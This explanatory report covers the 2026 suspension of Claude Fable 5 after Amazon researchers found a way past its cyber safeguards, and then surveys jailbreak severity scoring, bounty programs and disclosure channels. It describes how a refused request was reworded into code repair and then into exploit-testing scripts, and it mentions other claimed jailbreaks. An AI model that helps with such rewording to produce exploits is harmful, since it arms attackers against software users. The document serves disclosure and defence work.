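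## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: a finding that reached the government

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic, and then Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary. About a day later, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers for almost three weeks.

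### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block responses that appear to help with cyberattacks.

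*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the clearest account of who told whom. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing the new model, and Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading companies' models.

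*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports a different reason for the disclosure. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. The difference matters because a company that answers a government's question has less choice about whom to tell than one that volunteers a finding. Amazon's public statement does not settle which reason is correct, because the company said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

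At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear what they reported. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

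On Friday morning Bessent and other senior officials met to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his script, which greeted the model about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

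Anthropic therefore had the finding for at most about two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and one more day before the order. CERT/CC would have given a software vendor 45 days before publishing. But Amazon had not published anything, so its call to the government did not help attackers.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and runs a security company, has given the most detailed public description of Amazon's report. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models to review code for security issues. Some of it was open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities.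 Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports a different description of the problem from people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said it centered on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept. Both descriptions may refer to the same scripts, because a script that tests a repair by running the attack and checking that it fails would also demonstrate the attack on unrepaired code.

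Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The addition is significant because Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse to develop exploits.

Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, models including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it by running the same requests. A group of security experts made the same argument in an open letter to the administration. The letter is weaker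 evidence than it looks, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything, because they had asked for ordinary defensive work. But they did get past a safeguard, since Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems and then helped when they reworded it. Anthropic's explanation fits both facts. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and says Amazon's technique got into this margin but no further.

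### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (The Next Web, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

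Cai and Haslett reported that Amodei spoke to officials in three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), another version of their article. Sacks's "refused" is therefore fair if it means that Amodei would not withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon. The claim that he refused to fix the flaw at all has much less support. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to fix it, which it probably could not have done in 90 minutes. Still, officials who thought they had proof of a threat could easily have heard "this is minor" as a refusal.

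Anthropic complained in turn that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Anthropic did have Amazon's written report, which it had apparently shown to Moussouris before the order came. But the government's letter did not explain the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer that the concern came from this report, and it could not respond to any other evidence the government might have had.

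The government may have suspected that a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If attackers were using the technique, the government had a much better reason to hurry. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days in such cases.

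The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic should have released the model. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release, though a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that the government did not object. A June 2 executive order had called for security reviews of new models, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the review process existed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before the release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were already angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to more organizations than they had approved, including one they suspected of ties to China. Amazon's report may have given the administration a reason to do what some officials already wanted.

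### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, decided Anthropic's changes were not good enough and asked for more. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong and still wanted this gap closed.

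The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. The classifier satisfied the government, but if those tests were accurate, it did little to limit what an attacker could do.

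Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding, and some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A developer under pressure to close a reported gap quickly may make the product less useful to the people who repair software.

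### Pliny the Liberator's public claims

After the release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had also got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and an alleged copy of the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behavior. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

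Screenshots are not enough to verify Pliny's claim, because a chatbot's answer about explosives might contain dangerous instructions or only what a school textbook would say. An outsider would need the full answer, and preferably an expert, to tell which. Pliny's claim was much broader than Amazon's, so it would be more serious if true. Anthropic maintained on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

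No public evidence connects Pliny's posts to Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers made plain requests about code, whereas Pliny described an elaborate method that used several AI agents. Herrera and Nolan do not mention Pliny in their account of what led to the order, and Anthropic traced the order to Amazon's report. Officials may have seen Pliny's public posts on X, but the posts seem to have had less effect on them than a private call from Jassy.

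A third finding had even less effect. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The institute was testing the model with Anthropic's cooperation, and nobody appears to have demanded a recall over the result. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards after the institute's tests.

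### A draft scale for severity

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
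- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic then released scoring rules for what it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scores on the four criteria add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the provisional level if, for example, no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

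The table applies these rules to Amazon's finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak that unlocks all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities with one prompt. The scores are illustrative.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Hypothetical universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if weaker models can do the same | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Low: several vulnerabilities but only one exploit demonstration | High: most kinds of cyberattack |
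| Ease of weaponization | Low or medium: simple requests, then several manual steps | High: one prompt and no special skill |
| Discoverability | 0 or the full score | 0 while a trusted finder keeps it private; the full score once public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Amazon's finding gets the lowest level, CJS-0, only if Anthropic was right that weaker models gave as much help as Fable 5. If government testers found that Fable 5 had given even slightly more, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other three criteria would also count. Even a universal jailbreak would be CJS-0 if it worked on an old, weak model and gave attackers nothing new.

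Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner can detect the bug. This makes sense for a single bug that people have had years to fix, but it is less reassuring for a weakness that all the leading models share, because each developer could point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero.

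The discoverability rule also gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but the full score to one so easy to find that it might as well be public. Asking a model to fix some code fits both descriptions, so the rule oddly supports both scores. The rule also lowers a report's score because the finder behaved well, and a developer that uses the score to decide how fast to respond might take longer. Meanwhile, an attacker could find the same jailbreak independently, as often happens with software vulnerabilities.

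On November 22, 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. It is unclear how much of the draft the Frontier Model Forum used in its own severity framework.

### Who should do the grading

Anthropic published this scale after its most powerful models were suspended for almost three weeks, and on Anthropic's own evidence, the finding that led to the suspension gets the scale's lowest possible rating. The criteria could still be right, because it is sensible to ask whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new, and someone other than Anthropic can test the answer.

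Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale but object to developers grading reports about their own products, because a company that boasts of strong safeguards has a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. They want testers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Appeals would add little work, since only disputed reports would need a second opinion.

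The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, makes a similar objection and proposes moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, but the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the outcome. 0DIN already uses another system to score hundreds of reports a month for its bug bounty program. If every organization kept its own scale, a tester could receive several incompatible ratings for one jailbreak.

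Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too much on any single score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, but it does not measure whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether a particular company's systems are exposed. Similarly, a jailbreak is less dangerous in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself.

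CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, grade jailbreaks. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and choose a response that matches the risk. One of CNAS's four criteria, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also when the model carries out long tasks on its own. Government graders would have less reason than a developer to call a jailbreak minor, but in June the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, whose product it was judging.

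### Telling a government

White House officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings before the order, rather than relying on Jassy's word alone, and felt they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett. But proof that a bypass works does not show how much it helps an attacker. To find that out, the government needed to try the same requests on other companies' models, and there is no public evidence that it did so before the order.

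A shared scale would have made that gap obvious, though it might not have prevented the suspension. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the standard Mythos had set. On this view, even a minor bypass of Fable 5 matters because of the capabilities behind the safeguards. If Amazon could find one bypass within days of the release, another tester might find a worse one. Anthropic answered that it had predicted narrow jailbreaks before the release, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal one. A scale that grades each finding separately cannot settle how much one minor bypass reveals about the rest of the safeguards.

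Amazon followed the usual rule of telling the developer first, but this achieved little because the government heard within about two days. A developer can respond by repairing the model, but officials can order it off the market and may feel obliged to act before anyone has measured the threat. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government, Nolan reported. Testers might also hesitate to report small flaws to officials if doing so could lead to a recall.

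There are still good reasons to tell a government. When xAI did not answer Barton-Cooper's report about chemical weapons, an official could probably have got its attention faster than he could. A tester who goes to a government should send the full technical report, the developer's reply and the results of the same test on competing models. If nobody has run the test on those models, the tester should say so. Moussouris mentions only Anthropic's models in her description of Amazon's report. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' models, but officials still treated the problem as Anthropic's.

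When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also promised to notify the US government whenever it identifies a significant jailbreak, so a finding that testers report only to Anthropic may now reach officials too.

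## Where a chatbot flaw can be reported, and on what terms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run public bounty programs mainly for security bugs, such as a way into another user's account, and none routinely pays the general public for jailbreaks. A tester who has found a jailbreak must work out which program, form or email address accepts it, and whether using that channel means giving up the right to publish. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unusual in letting anyone submit one without signing an NDA.

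### What five developers accept

OpenAI has three bounty programs, and the one for security bugs pays the most. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also promises to credit finders who ask for it, in its own advisories and in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

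In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. One example is text written by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent (a chatbot that can carry out tasks such as browsing) and makes it leak the user's data (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that produce only rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix.

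OpenAI's biological bounty pays for jailbreaks, but only from people OpenAI has accepted. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the previous round, in which a single prompt had to make the model answer five biological safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The $25,000 reward was for the first person to do this. Anyone who succeeded later had signed the same NDA but had no claim to that reward.

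Anthropic has a similar private bounty for biological jailbreaks and a public one for security bugs. The May 2026 rules of the public bounty exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email to an address for model bugs. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address, for user safety. Which address people use may matter, given the automated reply Mindgard received. Anthropic could at least give the same address in both places.

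Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack in its bounty for AI vulnerabilities but accepts only three, and sends content violations to other channels. Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks and harmful content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Channel | Accepts | Who may submit | Payment | NDA | Publication and telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
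| OpenAI security bounty | Security bugs | Independent researchers | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | None announced | Allows publication, according to Longpre and colleagues |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions; no jailbreaks | Public, through an application on the program's site | Yes, amounts not announced | None announced | No terms announced |
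| OpenAI biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000; smaller awards possible | Yes | NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic security bounty | Security bugs; jailbreaks and harmful content go to an email address | Anyone not under US sanctions | Yes, for valid bugs | No | After written confirmation from Anthropic; free to report similar bugs to others |
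| Anthropic biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic biological form | Universal jailbreaks | Anyone | None announced | None announced | No terms announced |
| Anthropic cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | After agreeing on timing; free to tell other affected developers |
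| Google AI bounty | Security bugs and some prompt attacks; no jailbreaks or harmful content | Outside researchers | Yes, for bugs in scope | None announced | Allows publication, according to Longpre and colleagues |
| Meta | Security bugs; no jailbreaks or harmful content | Outside researchers | None for jailbreaks | None announced for jailbreaks | No terms announced for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Security bugs; model problems go to an email address | Outside researchers | None for jailbreaks | None announced for jailbreaks | No terms announced for jailbreaks |

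In a July 2024 version of its security bounty, OpenAI already excluded problems with its models and sent them to a feedback form. It said it might reward academic research on model safety, but only "in some very limited cases".

Several findings from earlier cases would have earned nothing from these programs. In *Killer Apps*, ordinary questions produced harmful answers without any attack on the chatbot's safeguards. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of xAI's model produced guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the private bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions mention only biology. A tester with a chemical weapons jailbreak would therefore probably have to email it to Anthropic, with no guarantee that anyone would read it.

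### Anthropic's closed and open programs

Anthropic's two programs for jailbreaks have almost opposite terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers biology. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of its newest model with the current classifiers. It scores their jailbreaks with an internal rubric, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

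Participants may tell others that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak outside the program, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic, however, may use, share or publish whatever they submit whenever it chooses, with no time limit.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If participants published the questions, others could build a jailbreak that worked on those questions and little else, and the test would no longer measure what it was meant to. Details of the classifiers would help attackers get past them. But neither reason applies to a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works. The program's stated aims also include collecting jailbreaks that are already public, and an NDA cannot protect anyone from those.

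In the cyber program, anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because after the suspension Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks.

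The timing supports their explanation, but the subjects also differ. When Anthropic announced the cyber program, it cited a long-held view in the security community that publishing vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. That reasoning is harder to apply to biology, because a software company can repair a bug within days of reading about it, but nobody can repair a weakness in the human body that quickly. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret for a long time, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that someone found a jailbreak, or how long Anthropic took to fix it.

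Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can report a biological jailbreak, including people who refuse to sign the NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. But the company promises neither payment nor a reply to people who use the form, so a skilled tester has little reason to spend weeks looking for a jailbreak to report.

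Even Anthropic's more open terms leave the developer in control of the date. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing, not even that a vulnerability exists, until they have written confirmation. It commits to acknowledging security reports within three business days. The policy itself sets no limit on how long publication can be delayed, though it links to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty. CERT/CC's rule is firmer because its 45 days run out whether or not the developer has replied.

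### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google says a bounty is not the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products.

A bounty works best when each report leads to one repair and the company can tell whether two people have reported the same bug. A jailbreak can have thousands of variants, and a company that paid for each would be paying people to reword them. Sorting reports also takes staff time. Anthropic reserves the right to close security reports as not applicable if they are theoretical and written by an AI, which suggests that it already receives too many. Feedback buttons collect bad answers from millions of ordinary users, which helps with a problem that a company can reduce but not eliminate.

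Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the repairs need not take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports them. The company trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, although the classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

Their more convincing objection is to the feedback buttons, which they tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no confirmation and cannot find out whether anyone acted on it. A separate form lets users report illegal content, with a warning that Google may do nothing. Both are for reporting individual answers, and neither has a place to describe a method that would produce many more like them.

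Google could refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still provide an address where an engineer reads reports of serious ones. If it did want to pay, it could avoid paying for endless variants by copying the biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which reward only universal jailbreaks and test them on a fixed set of questions. Under those rules, rewording an old trick earns nothing unless it defeats the current safeguards.

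### The policies of 264 AI vendors

The five companies are among the largest in the industry, and smaller ones often offer no way to report a flaw. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, counting each company once. They looked for each policy on the company's website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines.

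The researchers found no reporting mechanism at 96 of the companies (36%). The other 168 had at least a security contact, but only 48 companies, or 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 units, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

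The policies accepted some kinds of flaw far more often than others:

| Kind of flaw | Share of policies that put it in scope |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal, such as unauthorized access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) | 80% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model) | 71% |
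| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages presumably cover only the companies that take a position on each flaw. They can't cover all 264, because more than a third accept no reports. The share of all AI companies that openly invite jailbreak reports would therefore be much lower than 27%.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies, which include most model providers, explain which AI reports they want. The 115 "silent" companies accept security reports but do not mention AI, and many of them make applications built on generative AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", meaning they reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 of them have no channel, few can have considered AI reports and turned them down.

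A company that doesn't say whether it accepts jailbreak reports could be worse for a tester than one that refuses them. A refusal saves the tester the trouble of writing a report, and the company may name a better place to send it. If the company doesn't say, the tester can find out only by sending the report, and the person who reads it may apply the rules for ordinary software, as Snap's security team did with Mindgard's.

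The researchers also compared the policies with 320 entries in a public database of AI incidents and with academic papers on AI security. Most of the incidents involved unsafe content, while companies and academics paid more attention to technical vulnerabilities. This suggests that bounties direct testers toward flaws that security teams know how to fix and away from many that reach the news. Companies also generally clarified their policies after the academic work and the incidents had appeared.

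The study is a limited guide to what happens in practice. It gives a small startup the same weight as OpenAI, whose chatbot has far more users. A policy also doesn't show how a company handles reports, since a company that excludes jailbreaks may still fix one that someone reports. The study predates OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber program, which both date from 2026.

### A standard report and one form for everyone

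In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from computer security, machine learning, law and other fields proposed changes that would help even when a developer has no bounty. Testers would file standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would set up disclosure programs that accept a broad range of flaws, and would protect good-faith testers from legal action. They also wanted a way to pass reports on to every company a flaw affects.

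With a standard report, testers would know in advance which details to record, and a developer's staff would not have to write back to ask which model the tester had used. But the proposal depended on developers, because only they can widen their programs or promise not to sue. Longpre and some of the same co-authors have since built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, with the parts of the proposal that outsiders can build.

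One survey covered 12 reporting systems. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and the rest belong to incident databases, security coordinators and other organizations. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations in some way. The form for OpenAI's security bounty has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know these channels existed.

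The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and four from coordinating bodies such as CERT/CC. Testers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to judge them. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had previously found. They complained about unclear terms and questions that did not allow "unknown" as an answer, so the team changed the form.

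The finished version has eight steps and at most 30 fields, only six of which are required. The questions shown depend on earlier answers. An invented report shows how this works.

Suppose Nadia, a graduate student, finds a way to frame a request that gets chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write convincing scam messages that appear to come from a bank. She tries it 20 times on each chatbot, and it works 14 times on OpenAI's, 9 times on Anthropic's and 17 times on Google's.

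If she reported this by hand, she would need a different approach for each company. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, so she could ask for an exception or use its content-reporting form. Anthropic would probably turn her away from its cyber program, because it considers fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. She would then have to choose between the two email addresses. At Google, she could press the thumbs-down button.

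With FLARE-AI she begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? She answers no, because she knows of no victims.
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it? She answers yes, so the form adds questions about how an attacker would do so.
3. Does it involve sexual images of children, real or synthetic? She answers no. If she had answered yes, the form would have told her where to report such material and gone no further, since sending it could be a crime.

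She then selects the three products. The form links to each company's policies, which helps her name the rule that the answers break. Beyond the required fields, she adds the model versions, how she accessed them, the wording of the request and her success counts.

FLARE-AI turns her answers into a report that other organizations' software can read. She can download it without leaving a copy on the server and send it herself. Otherwise, the system suggests recipients based on the products she selected and sends the report to the ones she ticks, either through a direct software connection or to an official email address.

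Nadia should not tick every box, because an incident database might publish the exact wording, and anyone could then use it. The developers and CERT/CC do need that wording. For the database, she could fill in a second report that describes the problem only in general terms, and send it after the companies have had time to respond.

FLARE-AI has saved her from filling in several forms, but each company still decides by its own rules whether her report is in scope, and she will probably not be paid. Where FLARE-AI delivers by email, she may get an automated reply, as Mindgard and Barton-Cooper did. Longpre and colleagues have tested whether people can use the form, but they leave for future research whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

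They also acknowledge that a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their system does not store reports centrally, which reduces this risk, but every recipient keeps a copy. Smaller developers may also lack the staff to connect their own systems to it.

### CERT/CC and sharing between developers

CERT/CC is the most experienced of the organizations that Nadia could choose. It accepts reports about any company's products and lets reporters remain anonymous. Its form has 13 required fields. CERT/CC also asks whether the reporter has published the finding or plans to. Most of the other systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed don't collect this information, though people who receive reports told the researchers they need it to decide what to deal with first.

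CERT/CC has already applied its process to chatbots, most clearly in its April 2025 notice about Inception and a second jailbreak. Two CERT/CC staff members also helped write the FLARE-AI paper.

CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak fits, but a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice in reply to a plain question probably does not. CERT/CC specializes in software security, and judging whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone make a biological weapon takes different expertise. It can publish when a company fails to act but cannot force a fix. The threat of publication also puts less pressure on a company when everyone agrees that the most important part, the prompt, should stay secret.

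Without a coordinator, a warning may reach only the first company that receives it. Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. Under its security bounty, it also reserves the right to share a report with third parties when a fix requires it, and may choose to pay the finder $100 if another company then fixes the problem. Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages developers from warning one another.

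Developers may share some reports of flaws privately. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to reveal how much members use it. The forum could easily do so without describing any jailbreaks, for example by publishing the number of reports exchanged each quarter and how many led another company to change its model. Until it does, a tester has no reason to assume that telling one company has warned the others.

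### The proposal for a clearinghouse

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed that an independent organization take over much of this work. Outsiders whose identities it had checked could report jailbreaks to it all year. It would grade each report on a scale that all the leading developers had helped write, and outside specialists would judge the most dangerous answers. Then it would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay a reward from a fund the developers had paid into. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were, and how long the fixes took.

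The proposal is largely a response to the NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the NDAs have no end date and cover far more than the dangerous details. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak through one company's bounty may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, because it is unclear whether the NDA allows it. Officials and customers cannot learn how often the safeguards fail. Some capable testers also stay away. One commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the work in OpenAI's biological bounty was within their interests, but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

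In the meantime, they ask developers to limit the secrecy to full prompts and harmful answers, and to let participants tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak. Developers could do this without waiting for a new organization, and with little loss of security. It would probably embarrass them, since people would find out how many universal jailbreaks a company had paid for.

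Developers have reasons to be careful about whom they allow to talk about flaws. If a participant says only that a jailbreak worked by splitting a question into harmless parts, a skilled reader may still be able to rebuild it and try it on unfixed models. A finder may also believe that a company has fixed a flaw when it has blocked only one version. An agreement could address these risks by giving the developer a fixed period before publication, perhaps two weeks, to object to specific details but not to the publication itself.

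A clearinghouse would create a larger risk of leaks. It would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Notifying many companies and agencies at once would also spread each report to more people, a risk that Google Project Zero avoids by not sharing its reports by default. A clearinghouse could reduce the danger by sending the full prompt only to developers whose models it had shown to be vulnerable, and giving governments just the severity and the dates.

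Verification would be difficult too. The clearinghouse could run a prompt on the public version of a chatbot and have a biologist read the answer. But without the developer's logs, it would not know whether anyone had already used the jailbreak, or whether the company had been about to suspend the account. Only the developer can test a repair before release. An outside grade would therefore be a good check on how dangerous the answers are, but the developer would still have to supply much of the other evidence needed to judge the risk. The developer might also dispute the grade, and somebody would need the authority to settle the matter before the embargo ran out.

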